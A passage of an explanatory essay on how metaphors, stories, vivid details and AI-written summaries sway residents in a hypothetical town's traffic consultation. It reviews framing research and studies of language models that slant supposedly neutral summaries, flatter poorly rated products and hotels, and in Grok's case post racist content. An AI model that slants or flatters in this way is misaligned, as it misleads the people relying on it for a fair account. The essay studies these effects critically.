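Their other complaint, about the missing neutral version, is hard to address. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to rate how severe each description made crime seem. "Problem" scored 58 out of 100, while "beast" and "virus" scored 80 and 78, so replacing the image with a plain word also made the situation sound milder. An official who replaces the artery metaphor in a briefing with "congestion" may have the same effect.

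### Carrying the metaphor into the policy

The crime experiments described the policies in plain language. Real advocates tend to extend the metaphor to the policy, for example by saying a town has a blocked artery and then proposing a plan to "restore the flow". Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare tested whether extending a metaphor this way makes it more persuasive in *Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive*. They wrote short texts on ten issues, including housing, income inequality and cheating, with two metaphors and two possible answers for each issue. A separate group of 99 people matched the metaphors to the answers as the researchers intended 81% of the time, so the links were fairly obvious.

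Then 988 people read the texts and chose an answer. Sometimes the researchers worded each answer to continue the metaphor that suited it, as in "treat the problem" by reforming education or "attack the problem" with street patrols. Sometimes they swapped those verbs, and sometimes they left them out. They measured the share of choices that matched the opening metaphor. If the metaphor has no effect, that share is 50%, and each point above 50 means a two-point gap between the groups that read opposite metaphors.

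With plain answers, 51.3% of choices matched the metaphor, a gap of about 3 points between matching and non-matching choices. The gap grew to about 10 points (54.9% matching) when the answers continued the metaphor, and almost disappeared (50.1%) when the verbs were swapped. On the five issues where the extra wording clearly fit only one of the two metaphors, the gap reached about 18 points. Crime was not one of these issues, because "attack" can also apply to a virus and "treat" to a beast.

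The plain condition is probably the best single guide to the effect of a passing analogy, because it covers ten issues rather than one. Its three-point effect is much smaller than the early crime experiments suggested. But the larger figure matters for anyone who lets one AI system write both the summary and the questionnaire. A summary that opens with the artery analogy may do little harm if the survey then asks about "closing six streets to private cars", but asking about "clearing the town's arteries" recreates the condition in which metaphors had the largest effect.

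### What the averages show

Any one experiment may have used an unusually good or bad metaphor, so it helps to pool many experiments in a meta-analysis. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, compared metaphorical messages with literal ones and found an average effect on attitudes of r = 0.07. For two groups of equal size, this correlation corresponds to a d of about 0.14, the same as the invented gap in Tarnbridge's ratings. Studies from 2001 to 2015 give a similar average of r = 0.09.

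Sopory and Dillard also report r = 0.42 under the best conditions, when a single metaphor was new to people, came early, was not extended, and described something familiar. That is equivalent to a d of about 0.9, which is very large, but choosing the most favourable combination of conditions after the fact tends to inflate the result. It also seems to conflict with the finding that extending a metaphor makes it more persuasive. The two may be compatible, because Thibodeau and colleagues extended the metaphor into the answers people chose from, whereas a message that keeps up a metaphor about arteries for three paragraphs might just be tiresome. Both analyses of position suggest that a metaphor has more effect in the opening lines.

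*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) provides the most useful average for public consultations. It pooled 91 studies of political topics, with 34,783 participants, and found that metaphorical frames influenced people's judgement more than non-metaphorical ones did (d = 0.11). If half of Tarnbridge supported the street plan to begin with, a shift of that size would raise support to about 54%, or 44 more supporters in every 1,000 residents.

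That average combines two kinds of study. In 55 studies, researchers changed some of the words, for example by describing the euro crisis in terms of casualties and losing ground. The average effect was only 0.04, which would turn 50% support into 51.6%. The other 36 studies changed the underlying idea. For example, a news story can treat an election as a race without using any racing terms, by reporting who is ahead and who is catching up and leaving out what the candidates propose. The average effect in these studies was 0.22, which would turn 50% support into nearly 59%.

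That difference may not all be due to the metaphor. A story about who is winning contains different information from a story about tax policy, so readers may be responding to the content. The contrast is still useful for checking AI narrators' summaries. Someone looking for loaded words would catch "artery" but might miss a summary that discusses only traffic flow without using the word. These figures suggest that the second kind of summary is the greater concern.

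Beliefs changed more than attitudes, by 0.29 compared with 0.10, and there was no clear effect on what people intended to do. For changes of wording alone, the figures were 0.27 for beliefs and 0.03 for attitudes. A resident given the artery analogy might therefore become more convinced that cars are the centre's problem but hardly more inclined to support the closure. A consultation that asks only whether people are for or against the closure would miss most of this effect.

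These averages may be too high. Two of the three checks that Brugman and colleagues ran suggested that small studies with weak results were missing. Journal articles also showed larger effects than dissertations and conference papers (0.13 and 0.05), though that difference could be due to chance. But the averages may understate the risk in one respect, because every study in the pool compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical text. Two metaphors that push readers in opposite directions can produce judgements that are further apart than either set is from the judgements of people who read plain text. Requiring a non-metaphorical comparison excluded Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 experiments but kept all four by Steen and colleagues. Burgers worked on both the Brugman and Steen papers.

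A metaphor can also work against the people who use it. Describing cancer as a war makes a good slogan and may help with fundraising, but Thibodeau and colleagues cite work by Hauser and Schwarz that found it can make prevention, such as smoking less, seem less important. This is because people expect to win a war by attacking, not by cutting back. A council that talks about a "war on congestion" may similarly find that residents want enforcement cameras and lose interest in the bus timetable.

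Metaphors may have little effect on people with settled views. In the 2013 experiments, Democrats and Independents who read about a beast were 12 or 13 points more likely to choose enforcement than those who read about a virus, while Republicans were 3 points less likely. There were only 155 Republicans, so the small reversal means little, but earlier data also suggested that the metaphors hardly affected them.

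### Other kinds of frame

Metaphors seem to be among the weaker frames. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, analysed 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. A medium effect is conventionally a d of around 0.5, several times the average for metaphors. The frames in these experiments probably have larger effects partly because they often give readers a reason for a particular view. For example, calling a rally a free speech issue gives readers a reason to allow it.

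The same analysis found negligible effects on behaviour, and only small effects in the more realistic experiments where people met competing frames. That supports the view that a narrator's influence is real but limited, at least where somebody supplies the other frame. The result for behaviour offers councils limited reassurance, because consultation responses mostly express attitudes, which frames do change. A frame would probably make little difference to whether a resident responds at all, since that is behaviour.

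### Testing an AI narrator's own analogies

In the crime experiments, researchers deliberately chose pairs of metaphors that pointed to different remedies. An AI narrator's analogies might be weaker, or so conventional that nobody thinks about them. They might also be more effective, because the system can fit an analogy to the issue and keep using it through ten follow-up questions. The pooled studies of political metaphor stop at 2017, before today's chatbots existed, so they can't show which is true.

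Thibodeau and colleagues' design would adapt well to consultations. Researchers would first ask several AI systems to explain a real proposal, many times each, and record every analogy the systems use without prompting. A separate group would then match those analogies to the options in the consultation to find out which ones imply a remedy. An analogy that only makes a number easier to picture, such as ten bathtubs of water, might not imply any.

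Residents would then be randomly assigned one of three texts: the AI system's original explanation, the same explanation without the analogy, or the same explanation with a rival analogy of similar force. All three would need to have the same length and present the same facts in the same order, or the experiment would be measuring the effect of content again. Half of each group would answer a plainly worded questionnaire, and half would answer one the AI system had written to go with its summary. The questions should cover what people believe is causing the problem and whether they support the plan, and give them space to propose alternatives.

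Detecting effects this small takes a large experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22, the average for whole concepts, researchers need about 320 people reading each version. For 0.11 they need about 1,300, and for 0.04, the average for a change of words, about 9,800. If a council tests its new chatbot on 200 residents and finds no sign of bias, it will have learned almost nothing about the effect of the chatbot's analogies, because the sample is too small to detect effects of these sizes reliably.

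## What people remember from stories and vivid details

In most of the experiments on metaphor, people gave their judgement within minutes of reading a text. In a consultation, the gap is usually longer. A Tarnbridge resident might read the council's summary on Monday, go to a meeting on Tuesday and fill in the survey two weeks later. If by then they have forgotten the figures and remember only Ruth Amory's hardware shop, their answers may lean to one side even if the summary was balanced.

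Stories and vivid details can hold people's attention, stay in their memory, and change what they believe, but they don't always do all three. Someone might enjoy a podcast about the hardware shop, remember the cement for years, and still think the street plan is a good idea.

### The elusive vividness effect

Researchers have long struggled to confirm that vivid messages persuade better than plain ones, as many people who work in health campaigns and marketing believe (Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). In 1982, the psychologists Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and judged the effect "weak if existent at all".

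Six years later, Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson suggested why so many people believe anyway that vividness persuades. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. Participants in the crime experiments made the opposite mistake and overlooked the metaphor's influence.

Vivid details can even make a message less persuasive. Frey and Eagly (1993) found that people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. They suggested that the vivid material drew people's attention away from the argument.

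Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments, with 7,575 participants, that compared a vivid message with a plainer one. Some experiments added photographs or testimonials, while others replaced abstract words with concrete ones. On average, vividness shifted attitudes by d = 0.31 and intentions by d = 0.39. Without the outliers, the effects were 0.17 and 0.22. If half of Tarnbridge supported the street plan, a shift of d = 0.17 would raise support to about 57%.

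Even the lower figures may be too high, because the analysis left out studies that reported only that a result was not significant, without giving the averages. Those studies were the most likely to have found little effect. Most of the participants were students, and all but three of the experiments were about health or something for sale.

Memory may explain part of the inconsistency. Vivid messages had larger effects in studies where people recalled more of the content, although only eight of the studies on attitudes measured recall. Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980) found that vividness affected people's judgement only after a delay. In Shedler and Manis (1986), however, photographs affected both what people remembered and what they concluded, but the better memory did not seem to cause the different conclusions.

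### Stories and statistics a day later

Researchers have to measure the same person's belief twice to separate memory from persuasion. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann did this in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022) with made-up products, such as a restaurant. Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive. They knew that every share of positive reviews was equally likely, so without more information the best answer was 50%.

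Each person saw three products. For one they received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another they received a story, made up of a single review and six or seven sentences about the experience behind it. In one story, a rude waiter serves a man called Justin stale fish, and Justin decides never to return. For the third product they received no information. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later, and accurate answers improved their chance of winning $30. They knew in advance that the information would still matter the next day.

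The table shows the results for 984 people. The shift is the distance their estimates moved from 50%, in the direction the information pointed.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Shift in belief, a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the shift lost | 73% | 32% |
| People who recalled the type of information and whether it was positive or negative | 27% | 61% |

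Nobody learned anything new about the products overnight, so the change must come from memory. When Graeber and colleagues asked people to write down what they remembered, 45% of those who had read a story mentioned some of its details, while only 7% of those who had received a statistic could reproduce it.

Beliefs lasted better after stories than after statistics almost entirely because more people forgot the statistic altogether. Participants who correctly recalled what they had received kept their beliefs about equally well in both cases. When participants didn't recall it correctly, their beliefs went back almost to 50%.

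Emotion doesn't seem to explain most of the advantage stories have over statistics either. When stories described the experience in neutral terms, 49% of people still recalled them correctly, compared with 61% for stories whose details matched the verdict and 27% for statistics.

### Cues, similarity and interference

Graeber and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model of memory. A question acts as a cue, a prompt that brings memories to mind. The cue may bring back the right memory or a different one that resembles it. This competition between memories is called interference. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ideas to explain how people judge whether something is likely, often by recalling similar experiences.

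In the simplest version of the model, similarity runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and:

chance of recalling the right memory = 1 / (1 + total similarity of the other memories to it)

Suppose a Tarnbridge resident is trying to remember one of six figures in a briefing, and each of the other five has a similarity of 0.4 to it. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + 5 × 0.4), or about 33%. Ruth Amory's shop has less in common with the rest of the briefing. If its similarity to each of five other memories is only 0.08, the chance of recalling it is 1 / (1 + 5 × 0.08), or about 71%. (I.e. the advantage comes from being distinctive, and a statistic could have it too.)

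The model therefore predicts that adding context to a statistic should make it easier to recall. To test this, the researchers gave participants either a statistic or a single review with no details, then asked some of them to imagine a typical review and write it down. The exercise gave them no new information and made little difference to their immediate estimates. A day later, though, 43% of those who had done the exercise recalled what they had received, compared with 33% of those who had not. The remaining shift in belief was 7.3 points with the exercise and 5.4 without it.

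The model also predicts that stories can lose their advantage, and further experiments found that they did. When people learned about only one product, so that little else competed for their memory, beliefs based on a story and on a statistic faded about equally. With three products, beliefs based on a statistic faded more than those based on a story, and the difference was larger with six.

Stories also interfered with each other. In another experiment, everyone read the same favourable story about the interior of a bar, along with unfavourable stories about a café and a restaurant. When the other two stories also described interiors, the share of people who recalled the bar story fell from 47% to 37%, and the bar story's effect on beliefs the next day fell from 4.4 points to 1.3.

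People also found it harder to remember which information belonged to which product when the products had similar labels, such as Restaurants A, B and C, than when they were a restaurant, a bicycle and a video game. Consultations that call their options A, B and C might cause the same confusion.

The effect of the question's wording is less clear. The 2022 draft reported at best weak evidence that people recall a story better when it resembles the question, but the journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that they do. If that's right, a survey question about parking would bring Ruth Amory's shop to mind more readily than one about air quality.

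### A briefing the day before a meeting

Suppose an AI narrator sends out a briefing on Monday evening, before a public meeting on Tuesday. The briefing includes a survey in which four in five shoppers came to the centre on foot or by bus, which suggests that trade would survive the closure. It also includes the story of Ruth Amory's shop, which suggests the opposite.

If the results for products carried over exactly and the two effects added up, the statistic would make residents about 21 points more confident about trade on Monday, and the story would make them about 18 points less confident. Together they would raise confidence by around 2 points, which favours the plan. By Tuesday the statistic would raise confidence by about 6 points and the story would lower it by about 12, so the same briefing would reduce confidence by around 7 points.

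That calculation is only an illustration, because nobody in the main experiment received a story and a statistic that supported opposite conclusions about the same product. A reader who notices such a conflict might remember both the story and the statistic better, or might settle on one conclusion and remember that.

What residents remember also depends on the rest of the briefing. They could easily confuse six streets, 18 months, 210 lost spaces, 160 new ones and an eight-minute walk, but they would have only one shopkeeper to remember. If the narrator described ten shopkeepers with similar complaints, residents would probably confuse them too.

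People in a consultation can also look information up instead of relying on memory. Graeber and colleagues excluded participants who said they had written the information down, but a resident can bring the briefing to the meeting. An online survey that shows the summary directly above the questions gives people little time to forget it. The gap should matter most when people hear a podcast or watch a video and answer questions days later without any material to refer to.

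In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the researchers advise communicators to use statistics shortly before the audience acts and stories when there will be a delay. This is sensible advice for persuading people, but a council that wants to inform them could respond to the same result by showing the main figures again when they answer the survey.

### When a story turns out not to apply

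An AI narrator may also attribute a story to the wrong place. For example, it might say that a hardware shop in Tarnbridge closed after losing its parking, when the shop was in another town. If the council corrects the error and residents read the correction, any effect the story still has on their beliefs about Tarnbridge is called story residue.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, measured this with 1,500 people and four made-up companies. Participants estimated the share of analysts who had rated each company positively. Without further information, the best answer was again 50%. For each company, participants saw one analyst's verdict that it was good or bad, sometimes followed by a paragraph of reasons, such as how capable and trustworthy the managers were.

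Participants knew there was an even chance that the recommendation was about a different company. They gave an estimate, learned whether the recommendation applied, and then gave another. If it didn't apply, they should have gone back to 50%. After a bare recommendation, their final estimates were still 1.3 points away from 50% on average, in the direction of the verdict. After a story, they were 4.2 points away.

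The 3-point gap between them is small, with a d of roughly 0.17 judging by the spread of the answers. But it appeared even though people had money at stake, had just learned that the information was irrelevant, and had passed a test on what to do in that case. They had not simply missed the correction, because the gap was 4.4 points in a follow-up where they had to confirm that they had read it. In another follow-up, they learned that the story was about a different company before they saw it, and the gap was still 3.1 points. A warning before an inaccurate story may therefore be less effective than its writers hope.

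Musolff and colleagues think that stories lead people to imagine the company, which changes their general impression in a way they can't fully reverse. To test this, they asked people to describe the company aloud after learning that the recommendation didn't apply. People sounded more positive after a positive story than after a negative one, and the difference was about twice as large as after a bare recommendation. People were also slightly more confident in their estimates after a story (42 against 38 out of 100), although those estimates were further from the right answer.

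Half of the participants read the recommendations, while the other half watched an AI-generated analyst speak the same words. The story residue was 5.2 points with video and 3.3 with text. The residue from bare recommendations was also higher with video (1.7 against 0.9), so the gap between stories and bare recommendations was 3.5 points with video and 2.4 with text. The difference between those gaps could easily be chance, so the claim in the paper's conclusion that video amplifies the effect is stronger than the data allow.

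Another experiment replaced the persuasive stories with neutral ones. An analyst still called the company good, but then gave neutral details, such as that it makes software and has offices in several places. The gap was then 0.9 points, which is not clearly different from zero, and the paper reports that the effect disappears. Neutral wording may well be a useful safeguard, but the margin of error extends to 2.4 points, as large as the gap that persuasive stories produced in text, so the effect may only have shrunk. In the product experiment, people still remembered neutral stories better than statistics, so neutral wording might reduce the stories' lasting influence without making the figures equally likely to be remembered.

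The researchers also asked 2,000 people in two of the follow-ups whether they had used the irrelevant story. Among those who said they hadn't, answers were still 1.0 point away from 50%. This might mean that stories influence people without their knowledge, but the evidence is weak because the gap between stories and bare recommendations in this group was only 0.9 points and could plausibly be due to chance. Most of the remaining effect came from people who admitted that the story had influenced them but didn't fully correct for it.

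The paper calls the bare recommendation a statistic, although it is a single analyst's opinion. The story contains that opinion plus several reasons for it. So the experiment shows that an opinion given with reasons has more effect after it is withdrawn than one given without them. It doesn't show how much effect a real statistic, such as a survey of 500 shoppers, would have after being withdrawn.

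Zimmermann proposes countering false stories with equally emotional stories based on facts, according to ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026). None of these experiments tested that. A council that tried it would also be using emotional stories to persuade people, which is what it was worried about.

### Details that get in the way

Most of the details discussed so far supported the point people were supposed to remember. Education researchers have also studied "seductive details", which are interesting but irrelevant to the lesson. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) gives jokes, cat videos and background music as examples. The university's researchers analysed 58 studies with more than 7,500 students and found that people learned less when a lesson included such details.

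A newer analysis, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, covers 177 results from 50 studies and finds an average effect of g = −0.16 (g is d adjusted for small samples). The average student who gets the extra material would score at about the 44th percentile of those who don't. The extra material harms comprehension most, followed by recall. An earlier analysis by Rey (2012) covered 39 results and found a medium-sized effect, according to Australian Catholic University's *Seductive details*, so the estimate seems to have shrunk as the evidence has grown.

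This is consistent with the finding that context helps people remember a statistic, because an imagined review illustrates the statistic it goes with, while a cat video competes with the lesson. In a briefing, the fact that Ruth Amory's customers load cement at the door helps explain what losing the parking would mean to her, but her dog's name would not. If an AI narrator included the dog, the audience might pay more attention but understand slightly less of the plan.

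(The same distinction ought to matter for persuasion, but Blondé and Girandola found no clear sign that vivid details work better when they fit the argument.)

Irrelevant details can also make people less sure of things they have already learned. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave participants a story about thefts in a small town with two suspects. Each round's clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the real thief, a 30% chance of pointing to the other man, and a 25% chance of pointing to neither. The participants knew these figures.

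Someone who begins at 50% and sees a clue against one man should now think he is 60% likely to be guilty, because 45 / (45 + 30) = 0.6. A second clue against him should raise that to about 69%. Clues that pointed to neither man pulled people's estimates back towards 50%, though they should have changed nothing because they were equally likely whoever was guilty. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced these clues with a message that there was no new clue, and it was weaker when they replaced the whole story with coloured balls drawn from an urn.

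This could matter for a podcast in which two AI hosts chat between presenting facts. Even if their banter favoured neither side, it might leave listeners less certain about evidence they had just understood, which would help the side with the weaker evidence.

### Pictures of the street

AI systems can also illustrate a briefing, but pictures may be less persuasive than people often assume. One well-known study found that people believed a piece of scientific information more when a brain image appeared beside it. Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the image had little or no influence. Pictures also didn't stand out from other kinds of vividness in Blondé and Girandola's analysis.

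Most readers learn very little from a brain image, but an AI-generated picture of Bridge Street without cars would show them something they may never have seen, and it could help those who struggle to imagine the plan from a map. However, the AI system has to fill in whatever the council's paper doesn't specify. It might add sunshine, young trees and a busy café, which would make the picture partly a prediction that the plan will succeed.

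The video-walk experiment can't show how such pictures affect support for a plan, because both of its groups saw pictures. To find out, researchers could show one group of residents no picture, a second group a sunny car-free street, and a third the same street on a wet February day. If only the sunny picture raised support, residents would be responding to the weather and the café at least as much as to the absence of cars.

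### From products and companies to public issues

Made-up products and companies are useful in these experiments because nobody has an opinion about them. In Tarnbridge, almost everyone has parked in the centre, failed to park there, or waited for a bus. Those memories will compete with whatever the AI narrator says, which could make its stories fade faster. Or a story could remind a resident of their own bad experience with parking and affect them more than it would a stranger. We can't tell from the experiments which is more common.

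Participants also had no reason to want the restaurant to be good. On a contested issue, opponents of the closure may be more willing to remember Ruth Amory, and supporters may be quicker to point out that she is only one shopkeeper. People in political arguments also tend to repeat the same story many times, while participants in these studies saw each story once. Musolff and colleagues mention claims about voter fraud and welfare fraud as examples of false stories that persisted after correction, but they did not test them.

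Participants in the experiments were paid to give accurate estimates, which could be checked against the truth, whereas residents in a consultation say whether they support a plan and aren't paid for a careful answer. A resident might remember the shop, expect trade to fall and still want the closure because of the children walking to the library. Political metaphors also changed beliefs more than attitudes.

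The delays are also very different. One day is enough to show that statistics fade faster than stories, but not how much of either remains after six weeks, when both could be close to nothing. Musolff and colleagues measured story residue within the same session, so their results don't show whether it would last until the next morning.

In the laboratory, Musolff and colleagues could also tell participants that a story had no bearing on the company, and by design this was true. In politics, a story's relevance is open to dispute. If a story turns out to be about a shop in another town, it is no longer evidence of what has happened in Tarnbridge, but residents may reasonably think that something similar could happen there. A council can correct the name of the town, but it can't rule that the worry is irrelevant, because how much weight to give shopkeepers is part of what it is asking residents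 to judge.

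## Whether AI systems slant a neutral account unasked

In the experiments on metaphors and stories, researchers chose which way each text would lean. Tarnbridge council would presumably ask its AI narrator for a fair summary, so those results matter to the council mainly if the system slants the summary anyway. An unprompted slant is a lean in an AI system's text that nobody asked for.

### How an accurate text can lean

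If the AI has to fit the Tarnbridge parking figures into one sentence, it could write that the centre would lose 210 spaces or that the town would lose 50 overall. Both are correct, but Ruth Amory would probably prefer the first and the council the second. The AI also has to choose an order for its points, and many readers will stop before the end. It can describe the new spaces as "eight minutes' walk away" or "only eight minutes' walk away". It can write that the council would close the streets to cars or open them to pedestrians.

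Some of these choices depend on the input people give the system. *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* reports experiments on five families of open models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The models tended to reinforce assumptions in the user's question, to favour whatever came first or stood out in the prompt, and to reach different conclusions depending on whether the wording was positive or negative. If a council's paper opens with the officers' recommendation and leaves the objections to an appendix, a summary might favour the recommendation even if the model has no bias about traffic.

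Other choices come from training. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and picks up the usual ways of describing a strike or a road scheme. Developers then train it to give the kinds of answers they want. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, note that biases can enter at several stages and can be difficult to remove. Developers sometimes add them on purpose. The paper's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which posted racist and antisemitic material after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. A council summary is unlikely to be so extreme, but the supplier could also change an assistant's slant without the council changing anything.

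Even a request for neutral language can change the content. In *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), AI systems rewrote news articles in different tones. The instructions didn't mention quotations, but the neutral versions tended to quote people less often. In a consultation, a neutral rewrite could remove a shopkeeper's own words along with the loaded adjectives.

The same project produced a good example of slant by omission. One of the articles it considered was about a travel ban, and an expert reviewer noticed that a rewrite no longer mentioned that the man behind a bombing was Egyptian. Egypt was not on the list of banned countries, so the missing fact was a weakness in the case for the ban. (The researchers had asked for some versions to leave out opposing views, but a nationality isn't a view. They used a different article in their experiment.)

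### A history lesson from GPT-4o

Shu and colleagues tested for unprompted slant more directly than the other studies here did, using two events from American history. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour, and their campaign led to the first ethnic studies departments.

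The 1,912 American participants each read summaries of both events in one of four versions. One version came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told it to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they used survey data to give it a set of political opinions to write from. All four versions were factually accurate.

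Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | d, compared with Wikipedia | Groups of readers with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | None |
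| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 | Conservatives only |

The default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the ones GPT-4o wrote when given liberal opinions to work from. The paper describes the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a difference of a tenth of a point.

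The default effect is also the least certain of the three. It was statistically significant across all readers, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. That could be because the groups were small. An experiment needs about 800 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. If the researchers divided people evenly, only about 480 read each version, and a test on a third of them would miss such an effect about three times out of four.

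The researchers also ran Bayesian analyses, which can measure evidence that an effect is absent, and found moderate evidence that the default text had no effect within each group. This is hard to reconcile with an effect on everyone combined, since an overall shift must come from at least one of the groups. The effect is probably real but small, and could easily turn out to be smaller than 0.14 in a larger experiment.

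The experiment compares GPT-4o with Wikipedia, so if Wikipedia's account of the strike leaned a little to the right, a neutral summary would look liberal beside it. Shu and colleagues have some evidence against this. They also found that GPT-4o tended to write liberal-framed accounts of a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even without the instruction to act as a historian. This makes it less likely that the result was an accident of two Wikipedia articles. But the evidence covers only how one model writes about strikes, protests and riots, so we can't infer from it which way a newer model would lean on a street closure, where left and right may not be the main division.

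The conservative version had a clear effect only on people who were already conservative, while the liberal version affected everyone. The researchers suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leanings and produced a less effective text. If so, a council couldn't rely on cancelling an unprompted slant by telling the model to lean the other way.

### What summaries do to tone and order

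A model writing a history lesson can choose its material. A summary should be easier to keep neutral, because it can be compared with the original.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

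The researchers split each original into thirds and used software to score how close in meaning the summary was to the first and middle thirds. They counted a summary as over-weighting early text if it was closer to the first third by more than a set margin, which happened in 10.12% of cases.

The first figure doesn't show that the models lean in one direction. An earlier draft, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down the changes for four of the models. For the interviews, 7% to 9% of summaries turned a neutral text negative, and 9% to 13% turned a negative text neutral. For the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Reversals between positive and negative were rare.

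Slants in opposite directions would mostly cancel out if a chatbot wrote a new explanation for each resident, but if the council sent everyone to one summary on its website, they would all read the same text, with any slant it had. A council that publishes a single AI summary therefore has more reason to check it by hand than the averages might suggest.

Some of the 26% is probably measurement error. Alessa and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of a sample of reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of the originals and, independently, 8% of the summaries, about 15% of the pairs would contain an error. Three of the six models had measured rates of tone change on reviews close to that figure, between 14.5% and 16%. But star ratings don't always match what people write, so the labels may be more than 92% accurate.

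The paper's reviewers also pointed out that the study didn't compare the AI with human summarisers, who might change the tone just as often. Alessa and colleagues agreed that the study can't settle this, but replied that organisations still need to know whether the AI's error rate is acceptable. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, doubted their claim that every part of an interview deserves equal weight, because then there would be no point in summarising it. The chair's objection seems right for interviews, but in a consultation, what comes first in the document may simply be what the council wants to emphasise.

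Two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, both from 2025, changed the tone of 46% and 42% of the interviews, compared with 22% to 26% for the original four. The researchers added them after the draft, which had a lower average of 21.86%. All six models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to what a council would get today.

AI summaries of hotel reviews lean more consistently. *Soft Deception by Design* found that they made the sentiment more positive by 0.23 on average and by as much as 0.45, mostly for poorly rated hotels and those with few reviews. The effect disappeared for five-star hotels, whose reviews are already about as positive as they can be. It isn't clear whether AI summaries of public policy also make weak proposals sound better, but it would be worth checking because residents most need an accurate summary when a plan is bad.

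### The purchase experiment and the remedies

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of tone affects people's decisions. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the originals and in 84% after reading the summaries. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

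UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. The actual gap is 32 percentage points, so "32% more likely" understates it. But the claim greatly exaggerates the effect of an ordinary summary, because the researchers only used summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the draft's breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries did that. If the other 96% had no effect on sales, the average effect of a summary would be a little over one percentage point (0.04 × 32). The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change decisions, which is a good reason to look for the occasional one.

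Finding a remedy turned out to be difficult. The researchers tried 18, though some dealt with invented facts and not with slant. The draft gives these results for one model, Llama-3-8B, summarising product reviews:

| Remedy | Tone changed | Early text over-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased and cover everything | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Summarise each third separately, then combine | 15.1% | 15.1% |
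| Shuffle the sentences first | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Adjust the randomness of the wording as the model writes | 13.8% | 15.5% |

The best improvement in tone was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 1,000 reviews. All five remedies made the over-weighting of early text worse. Summarising each third separately did bring the summary closer in meaning to the whole original, so it may still be useful for avoiding important omissions.

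Making negative words less likely is an odd way to keep a summary faithful, because in a consultation it might tone down the objections. The council would then have added a slant while trying to remove one.

Most councils would first try telling the model to be unbiased. This instruction slightly reduced tone changes in the interviews, from 21.9% to 21.0%, and slightly increased them in the reviews. The clearest success was on a different problem, telling true news from false, where two of the three models tested did better when asked to state how confident they were. No remedy worked in every case, so a council that adds "be neutral" to its instructions would need to check whether the summaries have improved.

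### A slanted summary on a search page

Many residents will search for the scheme online and read the AI summary on the results page, without ever opening the council's own chatbot. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how much such summaries can affect readers. They told GPT-4o to emphasise only benefits or only harms, so the experiment measures how readers respond to a slant, not how often one appears unprompted.

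The researchers built mock search pages about four health topics: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order. Four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. Most of the 2,004 American participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. A control group saw the same results without a summary.

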